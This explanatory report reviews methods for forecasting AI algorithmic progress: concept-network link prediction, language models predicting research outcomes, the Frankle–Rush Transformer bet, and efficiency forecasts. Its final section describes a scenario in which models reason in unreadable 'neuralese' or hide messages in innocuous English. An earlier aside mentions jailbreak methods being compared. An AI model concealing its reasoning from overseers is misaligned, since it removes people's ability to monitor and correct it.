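The AI clusters that the new model predicts will grow include controlling robots with models that process both images and language, and using AI agents in space exploration. Either subject could boom because people apply existing algorithms to it.

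### Predicting links between concepts

Link prediction estimates which unconnected items in a network will later become connected. It deals with smaller units than whole fields. Krenn and colleagues applied it to AI research, using software to pick out recurring phrases from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers from 1992 to 2020. They removed phrases that were not concepts, which left 64,719. They linked two concepts if both appeared in the same paper's title or abstract, and gave each link that paper's date. The network has almost 18 million links.

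The filtering was imperfect. "Neural network" has the most connections, but "real world", "experimental result" and "large scale" are also in the top ten.

The network became the basis of Science4Cast, a competition that ran from August to November 2021. Entrants received all the links up to the end of 2017 and a list of one million pairs of concepts that were still unlinked. They ranked the pairs by how likely they were to become linked by the end of 2020, which made the competition a backtest, since the organisers already knew which pairs had become linked.

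The organisers scored each ranking by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

*Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Lu, 2022) describes the winning entry, which averaged the predictions of two models. One combined thousands of small decision trees, and the other was a neural network designed for graph data. The two did almost equally well in Lu's own tests, although the trees took 5 minutes to train and the neural network took 97. For the trees, the most useful information was how many new neighbours (linked concepts) each concept had gained in the previous one or two years. The share of neighbours that a pair of concepts had in common also helped.

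The runners-up, Tran and Xie (2021), in *Improving random walk rankings with feature selection and imputation*, fed 64 measures of popularity and similarity into a small neural network. The team in fourth place used hardly any machine learning. Moutinho, Coutinho and Buffoni (2022), in *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts*, started from the score

s = k₁ + k₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of links that the two concepts already have.

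| Method | AUC in the competition |
|---|---|
| Lu: decision trees and a graph neural network | 0.928 |
| Tran and Xie: small neural network | 0.927 |
| Tran and Xie: logistic regression, a much simpler model, with the same measures | 0.925 |
| Moutinho and colleagues: popularity, shared neighbours and the dates of links | 0.919 |
| Moutinho and colleagues: popularity only | 0.897 |
| Moutinho and colleagues: shared neighbours only | 0.871 |

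Adding two numbers achieves 93% of the winning entry's improvement over a random ranking. The models mostly predict that researchers will combine popular concepts with each other. The small differences between the top scores deserve little weight, especially because Moutinho and colleagues chose their final settings by trying several on the competition's own test.

After the competition, Krenn and colleagues compared ten methods over one, three and five years. Methods that received hand-picked measures of the network beat those that learned their own, including one built on a Transformer. The best method reached an AUC of about 0.93 for new links. For pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers, the best score was above 0.995. Krenn and colleagues could not explain why this score was so high, but a likely reason is that such pairs usually involve very popular concepts,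 which makes them easy to tell apart from random pairs.

### Predicting which links will matter

A link doesn't show whether the work behind it was good. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) also tried to predict importance, using citations as a rough measure. Their project, Impact4Cast, covers optics and quantum physics instead of AI, and draws the links among its 37,960 concepts from 21 million papers.

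A neural network was trained on pairs of concepts that were unlinked in 2016 and on the citations that papers combining them had received by 2019. It then predicted which pairs still unlinked in 2019 would collect at least 100 citations by 2022, with an AUC of 0.948 on 10 million pairs.

That score combines two predictions, whether anyone will study the concepts together and whether the result will be widely cited. Gu and Krenn then looked only at pairs that did become linked, and tested how well the network could distinguish those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. The AUC fell to about 0.67, so most of the 0.948 came from recognising the many pairs that nobody would study together. Even this second test was easier than real forecasting, because it left out every pair with 6 to 99 citations.

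Of all the pairs unlinked in January 2023, the network ranked "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" highest, a pairing Gu and Krenn describe as a very high-risk bet. Both subjects are popular, but popularity alone is no reason to expect a discovery that joins them.

### Why a high score can mislead

A method can have an AUC above 0.9 even if most of the links it predicts never form, because AUC doesn't depend on how rare links are. Suppose one pair in 10,000 becomes linked, and a method finds half of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Among 10 million pairs, 1,000 become linked and the method finds 500 of them. It also flags about 500,000 pairs that stay unlinked, so about one in 1,000 of its predicted links forms.

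In general, the share of flagged pairs that become linked is

precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of all pairs that become linked, r the share of those that the method finds, and f the share of the others that it flags by mistake. The table gives some examples. The second row uses a result from Gu and Krenn's network, which found 83% of the pairs that gained at least 10 citations while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. The one-in-10,000 rate is illustrative. The 0.178% is the rate Lu found for AI concepts between 2014 and 2017.

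| Pairs that become linked | Share found | False-alarm rate | Flagged pairs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% | 10% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.01% | 33% |
| 0.178% | 50% | 5% | 1.8% |

Only the third row meets the FUSE standard. For a method that finds half the links to be right in a third of its predictions, its false-alarm rate must be about as low as the share of pairs that become linked. A higher rate makes the lists enormous. Lu's network had about 2.1 billion unlinked pairs in 2014, so a 5% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged more than 100 million of them.

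If only one pair in 10,000 becomes linked, a method that is right one time in 1,000 is still ten times better than picking pairs at random. The top of a ranking can also be much better than the rest. The pairs that Gu and Krenn's network ranked highest later received over 1,000 times as many citations as the average pair. Such a list could help a researcher looking for ideas to read about, because a poor suggestion wastes only a few minutes.

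A ranking also lacks the probabilities that a forecast needs. Because links are so rare, Lu kept every pair that became linked in the training data and only a small sample of the others. About 13% of the training pairs became linked, compared with roughly 0.2% in the whole network, and a model trained on such data gives probabilities that are far too high. They can be corrected with

true odds = model's odds × (odds in the real network ÷ odds in the training data)

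where the odds of something with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). If the real rate is 0.178%, a pair to which the model gives a 50% chance has a true chance of about 1.2%. The correction leaves the order of the pairs, and so the AUC, unchanged. But using the uncorrected figures as forecasts would give a terrible Brier score.

### From a predicted link to a working algorithm

Suppose that in 2018 a model had predicted a link between "attention" and "memory bandwidth". The prediction would have looked correct a year later, when Shazeer proposed multi-query attention. But it would not have included the invention, which was to share keys and values between heads. The same link would have formed if someone had described the problem without solving it, or had tried a remedy that failed.

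The Transformer would have been harder still to foresee in this way. Earlier papers already mentioned attention and machine translation together, so there was no new link to predict. The Transformer was new because it left out recurrence and convolutions, the standard ways of processing text at the time. Its abstract mentions both to explain that the design does without them, but a network of concepts would record those mentions as links between attention and the methods it replaced.

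Link prediction also cannot identify a concept that doesn't exist yet. About a third of the pairs in the Science4Cast test included a concept that had no links in 2017. These concepts were on the test's concept list only because the organisers had compiled it from papers up to 2020, so a forecaster in 2017 could not have included many of them.

Popularity is also a poor guide to surprising discoveries. Krenn and colleagues point out that the most predictable links are unlikely to surprise anyone, and that unexpected combinations of distant subjects often have more impact. The two ideas behind the maser, for example, would probably have shared few neighbours, so a model that scores pairs higher for shared neighbours would have ranked this pair low.

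A three-year forecast also doesn't show when in those three years a link between two concepts will form. Combining forecasts for one, three and five years would give a rough date, but only for the first paper to mention both concepts. A working method might follow years later, and might be adopted even later.

These forecasts may be more useful for estimating a hazard rate. If they show that a topic will attract ten teams instead of five, and each team has an independent 13% chance of success per year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year rises from 50% to 75%. The number of papers can roughly indicate the number of teams, but not each team's chance of success.

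### What the public record leaves out

All these methods assume that new technology leaves recognisable traces in public papers and patents, which IARPA called a fundamental hypothesis of FUSE. This assumption has become doubtful for AI because leading companies keep many of their methods secret. For example, someone who followed only papers would have recognised the advance behind OpenAI's o1 about four months late.

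Secrecy continued in 2026. For example, METR's report on Anthropic contained redactions. This secrecy makes a fall in the number of papers on a topic hard to interpret, because researchers may have lost interest or may have found something too valuable to publish.

Some advances are public but don't begin as papers, such as position interpolation, which started as a blog post.

AI tools create the opposite problem, since they can increase the number of papers faster than the number of discoveries. The two proofs about unclonable encryption from July 2026 and the paper that merged them would count as three papers, although they contain essentially one result.

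Measuring shares instead of counts removes this distortion only if AI increases output equally across topics. Suppose a topic has 100 of a field's 10,000 papers. Over three years, AI tools double the number of papers on that topic, because it is fashionable or easy to automate, and increase the number in the rest of the field by 20%. The topic's share rises from 1% to 1.7%, or by about 18% a year, well above the 8% that counts as exceptional growth, even if researchers are making no more discoveries than before.

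Networks of concepts may be even easier to distort. If someone asks a language model for a paper that combines two concepts and posts the result, its abstract will mention both, and the network will link them whether or not the combination is useful. Science4Cast tested predictions only up to 2020 and Impact4Cast only up to 2022, before such papers were easy to produce. A model trained on those years reflects how often human researchers combined ideas when each new combination took weeks or months of work.

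## Language models as predictors of research results

A network of concepts can suggest which ideas researchers will combine, but not whether the combination will work. A forecaster can ask a language model trained on research papers more specific questions, such as which of two described methods will do better, what a described experiment will show, or what will come next given a field's recent papers. The answers count as forecasts only if the results appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

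### Recognising real results

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) describe an early test, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took neuroscience abstracts published in 2023 and changed the result in each, for example from an increase in brain activity to a decrease. The test has 200 pairs of original and altered abstracts, and the task is to pick the original in each pair. They measured how well each language model predicted the words of both versions, and counted the version with the lower average loss as the model's choice.

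The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must also have used the background and methods. They were right more often when the difference in loss was large, which makes that difference a useful measure of confidence.

BrainBench is easier than a real forecast. It offers only two possible outcomes, and scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so even the background may hint at it. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well. A high score may therefore come more from learning patterns in scientific writing than from reasoning about the brain.

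### Choosing between two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) describes a similar test for AI methods. Wen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract ideas and results from conference papers. Each pair in the test consists of two ideas compared in the same paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, with summaries that leave out the results. The winner is the idea that did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

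This gave them 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4.1, their main model. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers. Over four rounds of rechecking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a copy of GPT-4.1 on the 6,000 older pairs. The finished system searches for relevant papers from before the cutoff and passes summaries of them to this model. It picked the winner in 77% of test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% even with the same search tool, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 scored about the same or slightly better. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first gave only 48%.

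Wen and colleagues describe the untuned models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes this hard to judge. They asked about each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so flipping a coin for each question would score 25%. A score of 52% could come from some skill and many inconsistent answers, or from consistent answers and no skill.

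They also recruited 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 difficult pairs. Each specialist spent about nine minutes per pair. The majority vote of each topic's five specialists was right on 48.9% of pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%. Counting only the best specialist in each topic, chosen after the results were known, raises the human score to 60.0%. The system beat the majority vote by seven pairs (29 correct against 22), so the true size of its lead is very uncertain.

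Authors rarely publish a new method that loses to older ones, so a model could score well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy hardly changed when the older idea had won. They also had a language model propose other shortcuts, such as favouring specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. The system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it didn't, so it may have relied partly on such shortcuts.

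The cleanest test used ideas that had never appeared online. For an earlier study, researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each of 35 ideas, about half from people and the rest from an AI system. The fine-tuned system correctly predicted 21 of 33 comparisons between a new idea and a baseline (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

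In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on pairs from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1% under the same two-order rule, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Their training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model could have learned from papers newer than the ideas it was judging. On results from 2024 onwards in other areas of machine learning, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. The change of subject may explain part of that drop. On pairs from Wen and colleagues, a variant trained to reason scored 67.5%, about ten points below their own system.

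### Predicting new experiments

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) used new experiments, so no model could have read the results. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning competitions, and five models predicted the resulting scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the outcomes, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no match. Under a simple statistical model, the gain of a predictor's top-ranked idea over an average idea is, on average, √R² times the best idea's gain, or about 70% of it here.

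All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This matters because people most want to predict the largest effects. The 82% may also overstate how well the models would predict in practice, since Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. A laboratory has to choose among ideas that are all meant to help.

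Records of earlier experiments can help language models predict research results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 experiments in training and running language models. Giving models lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the results by 0.27. It also raised the best gain they found with a fixed number of selections by 15.8%. Companies keep most of their records private, so they may be able to forecast their own results better than outsiders can.

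Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, found less benefit. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers and forecast whether each would pass a threshold. Their forecasts beat the base rate, but Kanke could not show that running a model's top choice was better than running the experiment it had listed first.

Predictions are much less accurate in the natural sciences when models have to do more than choose between two answers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, many of which asked for a number or a written answer. The models got 14 to 26% right and human experts about 20%, but the experts were better at judging which questions they could answer. They were right about 80% of the time when they thought an outcome very predictable, and 5% when they thought it impossible to predict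 without running the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they rated the outcome. Luo and colleagues got a useful measure of confidence from the models' losses, so asking a model how sure it is may be the wrong way to measure its confidence.

### Predicting what researchers will do next

A model can choose between ideas only after someone has proposed them. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write the abstract of a future AI paper from the earlier papers that most influenced it. Another model rated each abstract's similarity to the real one from 1 to 10. GPT-5 scored 5.6, and a version that could search the older literature scored 5.9. Submitting one of the earlier papers at random scored 4.3. The models' modest lead depended on being told which papers the future paper would draw on, which no forecaster knows.

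In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the models no such hint. They supplied papers on a topic up to a cutoff date, asked for five ideas, and checked whether any of the ideas matched a paper from the next three to four months. GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 49% of 624 cases when it read recent abstracts, and in 76% when it first condensed the literature into a paragraph. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 95%.

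The small model is unlikely to be the better forecaster. Its ideas were broader, and a broad idea is more likely to match at least one later paper when each topic has an average of 313. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the model's lead came from this breadth.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from six models with papers from 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and general methods as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. They reached only 18% of the human level at matching ideas. The proposals that no human paper shared do not seem to be neglected opportunities, because experts who did not know their source rated them lowest.

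Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, also tested predictions of timing. Their questions cover 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether a described result would appear by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

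All six models predicted dates that were too late, by a median of 4 to 26 months. Wu and colleagues scored a date that was m months off as e^(−0.1m), so an exact answer gets 1 and an error of six months gets 0.55. The best model averaged 0.50 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.27. Answering every question with the events' average date would have scored between 0.58 and 0.86, depending on which events came after the model's cutoff.

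That comparison is unfair to the models, because nobody could have known the average date in advance. The list also contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, so any forecaster who allowed for longer waits would look too pessimistic. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, which left only seven months for the events to happen.

Questions about events that have not happened yet avoid this problem. When the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, stood at 79.6% in April 2026, Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. One question can't establish that the models generally predict too late.

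### Keeping later knowledge out

Leakage occurs when knowledge from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates this with a 20-billion-parameter model that had to identify which of two rival theories had reinterpreted the evidence, in three historical cases and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% when neutral labels replaced them. Even with neutral labels, it identified relativity every time because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called, so removing names does not always prevent leakage.

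The table lists the main guard in each test and a way that later knowledge could still get in.

| Test | Guard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Checks for memorised text; a small model trained without the test abstracts | Background that the authors wrote after seeing the result |
| Wen and colleagues | Ideas from after the cutoff; a search tool limited to older papers | Early versions that were online before the cutoff |
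| Mule and colleagues | No idea in both training and test sets | Training papers newer than the test ideas |
| Bansal and colleagues | New experiments | Public solutions to the same competitions |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Papers from after March 2025; no web search | Earlier talks or reports of the same work |
| Ajith and colleagues | Author and citation records as they stood at the time | The future paper's own sources, given as a hint |
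| Li and colleagues | Only papers from before the cutoff as input | Later papers in the models' training data |
| Wu and colleagues | The earliest public date of each advance | A list made up only of advances that happened |

The strictest way to keep later knowledge out of a model is to train it only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters. Its developers taught it to answer questions using answers taken from historical documents. Examples written by a newer model, which are often used for this, would have brought in modern knowledge. The developers tested TypewriterLM on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found that its knowledge broadly matched the intended cutoff.

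Language models trained only on old text have rediscovered little so far. Hla's model, trained on text from before 1900, mostly failed. One likely reason is that these models are small. Even Talkie, which *Time Machine Experiments* counts among the largest of them, has only 13 billion parameters.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) suggests a deeper reason why language models fail to predict some discoveries. It argues that these discoveries change the set of possible explanations, which a model cannot do by finding patterns in old text and drawing conclusions from them. Max Planck's proposal that energy comes in discrete amounts, for example, had no place in the mechanics of his time. The paper does not test this argument, which may apply to few AI algorithms. Multi-query attention, for instance, only changed how existing parts share data.

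Researchers can also bias a backtest with hindsight by adjusting a method until it predicts the past well. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes rules against this, including a ban on overwriting earlier results, and tries them in astronomy. In a related backtest, *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) generates questions from papers published up to a fixed date and scores the questions by what the field did in the next five years.

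Researchers could run a comparable test for AI by training a model on text from before June 2017 and asking it for a faster way to train translation systems. Far more text is available from before 2017 than from before 1931, but many of the web pages have since been edited, so developers would need copies saved before the cutoff.

### From better choices to earlier dates

A model that picks better ideas can shorten a search, but the length of the search also depends on how fast people test ideas. Suppose a laboratory has n ideas, only one of which works, and tests them in the order a model ranks them. If the model ranks the working idea above any given failure with probability a, the average number of tests needed to find it is

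1 + (n − 1) × (1 − a)

The table shows the average wait for 100 ideas. Wen and colleagues' system was 63.6% accurate on unpublished ideas and 77% accurate on its full test.

| Accuracy | Average number of tests | Wait at 20 tests a year | Wait at 100 tests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 50.5 | 30 months | 6 months |
| 63.6% | 37.0 | 22 months | 4 months |
| 77% | 23.8 | 14 months | 3 months |
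| 90% | 10.9 | 7 months | 1 month |

Raising a language model's accuracy at predicting research results from chance to 77% roughly halves the wait for a new algorithm, while testing five times as many ideas a year cuts it to a fifth. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the arrival date from the model's accuracy alone.

The calculation assumes that the list includes the idea that works, and the results from *IdeaTaste* suggest that a list written by a model would often omit it. Accuracy on published pairs also may not carry over to finding one success among 99 failures, because most published ideas worked at least fairly well.

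The model must also predict the right kind of success. Developers later adopted multi-query attention for its speed, but a perfect predictor of translation quality would have ranked it below standard attention.

Some AI research agents already use predictions to save time. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) describes one that compares candidate programs and discards the less promising ones without running them.

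*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much good choices speed up research. Models and human experts designed experiments for eight AI research tasks and interpreted the results. The same AI system wrote all the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best expert on each task with 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

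This speed-up applies only to choosing and running experiments, and the tasks were designed to give quick feedback. Suppose a new training method takes 20 months of small experiments and another 10 months to test and train at full scale. If better choices make the first part 2.3 times as fast and leave the second unchanged, the total falls from 30 months to about 19. It would fall to 13 months only if both parts sped up by that much.

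## Forecasts by experts, forecasting tournaments and bets

Researchers can collect thousands of forecasts from language models in a day. People make far fewer, and most of their public forecasts about AI predict its capabilities rather than the algorithms it will use. The best-known exception is a bet between two researchers.

### The wager on the Transformer

Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. People bet play money on the result in Manifold's market *Is attention all you need?*, which reproduces the bet's wording.

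That October, in *Podcast episode*, Potts (2022) asked Rush about the bet. While writing a talk on how Transformers had changed in five years, Rush had concluded that their core design had not changed in any important way. Progress had come from data, pretraining and extensions, and he wondered whether that could continue for another five years. He was also impressed by S4, a state space model, which updates a fixed-size running summary with each token instead of comparing the token with all earlier ones. Rush called himself an optimist who wanted to believe that someone in a small laboratory could still invent something radically new.

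Even so, he expected to lose. Developers of very large models have to plan years ahead, so he doubted they would risk a major change even if a better architecture existed. He also saw a self-reinforcing loop in which companies build chips for the Transformer because it works, and those chips make alternatives harder to explore.

Frankle argued from history in a May 2023 interview, Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, saying that Transformers still hadn't replaced convolutional networks for images and that recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, had lasted for decades. He was also sceptical of published alternatives because his company had often implemented promising papers and found an unreported flaw. According to TubeGraph's summary of a later interview, he thinks a good architecture takes about a generation to find.

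His argument implies a rough base rate. The LSTM dates from 1997 and the Transformer from 2017. If a new architecture takes over about once every 20 years, the chance of replacement is about 5% a year. At that rate, the Transformer had about an 80% chance of lasting from October 2022 to the end of the bet (0.95^4.25). The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single replacement, and far more people now work on alternatives than in the LSTM's time.

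### How the odds moved

Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) is nearly the same question, written by will_aldred and elifland for users of a forecasting site. It opened in May 2024. In about September 2024, the combined forecast of the 13 people who had answered was 72%. It later reached 90%, with 16 forecasters, and by November 2025 it was 98%, with 19.

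Part of that rise needed no new information, because an architecture is more likely to survive one more year than two. If a forecast gives the Transformer a chance p of lasting the remaining t years, the yearly chance of replacement is

1 − p^(1/t)

The table applies this to both sites, with approximate dates.

| When | Site | People | Chance that the Transformer still leads | Implied yearly chance of replacement |
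|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Metaculus | 13 | 72% | 13% |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 126 | 56% | 34% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 19 | 98% | 2% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 129 | 64% | 47% |

If the chance of a replacement had stayed at 13% a year, the Metaculus forecast would have risen from 72% to about 85% by November 2025 just because time had passed. It rose 13 points more than that because the forecasters, some of them new, had come to think a replacement much less likely.

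The odds on Manifold make little sense as a forecast of new architectures. In April 2026 the market had less than nine months to run, and hardly anyone would put the chance of the Transformer being replaced in a given year near 50%. Traders were probably unsure in part about how the question would be judged. They also have little reason to correct a price when they must wait months for a small profit in play money. One trader who had bet against the Transformer sold their position because they expected researchers to stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

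If Frankle wins, the last Metaculus forecast in the table will have a Brier score of 0.0004 and the last Manifold forecast 0.13. If Rush wins, they will score 0.96 and 0.41. The Metaculus forecast is better only if the true chance of Frankle winning is above 81%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

The bet was still open in early December 2026, with about four weeks left.

### What counts as a Transformer

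Frankle's colleague Abhinav Venigalla said in the 2023 interview that the bet depends on what counts as attention. Since then, developers have built many hybrids, which combine attention with a method that needs less computation for long text. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons in standard attention, which compares every pair of tokens, but only doubles the computation in a state space model.

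*The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) surveys these designs. Some hybrids alternate different kinds of layer, and others run two kinds side by side and combine the results. MiniMax-Text-01, a large Chinese model, uses standard attention in only one of every eight layers and lightning attention, which needs less computation, in the rest.

The survey also explains why developers keep some standard attention. A model with a fixed-size summary can't recall unlimited details from a long text, however much its developers train it. For some tasks, such as finding the most similar documents in a collection, computer scientists have proved that no method can avoid quadratic growth in work unless a widely believed conjecture is false. These results make an architecture without any attention less likely to become dominant, but they aren't evidence against hybrids.

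It is unclear from the bet's wording whether a model with one attention layer in eight is "Transformer-like". A trader on Manifold reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models, and Rush apparently said they count as Transformers if the experts are Transformers. When another trader asked about Jamba, a hybrid with state space layers, the only answer came from a fellow trader, who thought it would probably count. In 2022, Rush wasn't sure how to treat a diffusion model (which produces its output by gradually removing noise) made mostly of Transformer blocks, and said he would have to ask Frankle.

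This may not matter if ordinary Transformers still lead. On July 25, 2025, Fichtl and colleagues checked the rankings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. None of the top ten models was known to be a hybrid or to lack standard attention, and MiniMax-Text-01 was the only such model in any top 20. Alternatives did better at around 1 billion parameters, where Samba and RWKV-7 beat Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on several tests. But models that small don't set records on most benchmarks.

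The qualification "known to be" matters because if a company has secretly built its best model as a hybrid, Frankle and Rush may have to settle the bet without knowing it. Frankle will most likely win, either because the best models are ordinary Transformers or because the two agree that hybrids are close enough to Transformers to count.

### Forecasts of efficiency gains

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast when developers would have enough effective compute to train a transformative model, roughly one that could do most of the work people do. This required forecasting algorithmic efficiency. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reproduces that part of the report.

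Cotra started from a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six leading models released from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Software for a class of optimisation problems had improved at a similar pace, with its running time halving every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

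She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model. Researchers could work directly on image recognition because it had a clear benchmark, but nobody could measure progress towards a model that didn't exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She settled on a gain of about 30% a year, while recent estimates for language models are around threefold a year.

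| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Time for compute needs to halve | Gain if the rate lasts six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold | 32 months | 4.8-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 23-fold |
| Later estimates, language models | 3-fold | 8 months | 730-fold |

Over six years, Cotra's rate falls short of the measured rate by a factor of about 150. Her downward adjustment of the image recognition study's figure accounts for a factor of 4.7, and the figure itself was too low by the remaining factor of 32. She would therefore have been far too low even without the adjustment.

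Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains. The original figure may also have understated progress in image recognition itself, where Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that efficiency was doubling every nine months.

The assumed yearly gain from algorithms had a large effect on the forecast. Training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, effective compute rises 1,000-fold in 2.9 years if algorithms add a threefold gain each year, but in 4.5 years with Cotra's 1.3-fold gain.

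Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which built on Cotra's, also forecast much too little growth in effective compute, though reviewers disagree on the size of the error. Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year when it grew 10.7-fold, while *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* puts the growth in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold and the real figure at about 12-fold.

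Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist soon cited this admission and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing with two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that she had used a single fixed rate instead of a range. A range from 1.3-fold to threefold would have included the later estimates and shown readers how much the model's forecast depended on the rate.

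In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), forecasters predicted some of the same quantities. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* matches the tournament's questions to Cotra's assumptions about hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. The forecasters included superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. For hardware, the comparison uses their median price forecasts for 2024 and 2050 to calculate how fast prices would have to fall between those years.

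The same calculation can turn forecasts of efficiency into a yearly rate, but forecasters must first choose a task for measuring efficiency. Forecasters in a tournament could predict progress on an old image benchmark perfectly and still be badly wrong about language models, as the AlexNet figures show.

### Dated forecasts of new methods

Few forecasts give both a particular method and a date. One of the clearest is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. The forecast, which *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes, concerns models that reason without writing out the steps as text.

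A reasoning model normally writes out its steps as tokens and reads them back. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6, bits of information. Inside the model, the same step exists as a list of several thousand numbers. "Neuralese" means feeding that list back into the model's early layers, which could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a token, but people would no longer be able to read the model's reasoning.

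Researchers at Meta had published a version of neuralese in 2024, so *AI 2027* forecast when companies would adopt it rather than when it would be invented. Kokotajlo and colleagues believed that no leading company used it yet, because it makes training inefficient. Each step needs the numbers from the step before, so the model can't process a whole text at once during training, as a Transformer normally does. They forecast that by April 2027 researchers would have reduced this inefficiency and increased the benefit enough for neuralese to be worth using.

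That date is still four months away, and the scenario gives the forecast no probability of its own. It allows that models might instead think in an artificial language or learn to hide messages in harmless-looking English, either of which would serve the same purpose in the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that models might still be reasoning in mostly honest English. A strict grader should count only neuralese as a success.

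In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the speed the scenario described, which suggests that its April 2027 date for neuralese is too early. If neuralese slowed by the same amount, the 24 months from the scenario's publication to that date would become 37, moving the date to about May 2028. But overall progress is weak evidence of when any one method will arrive.

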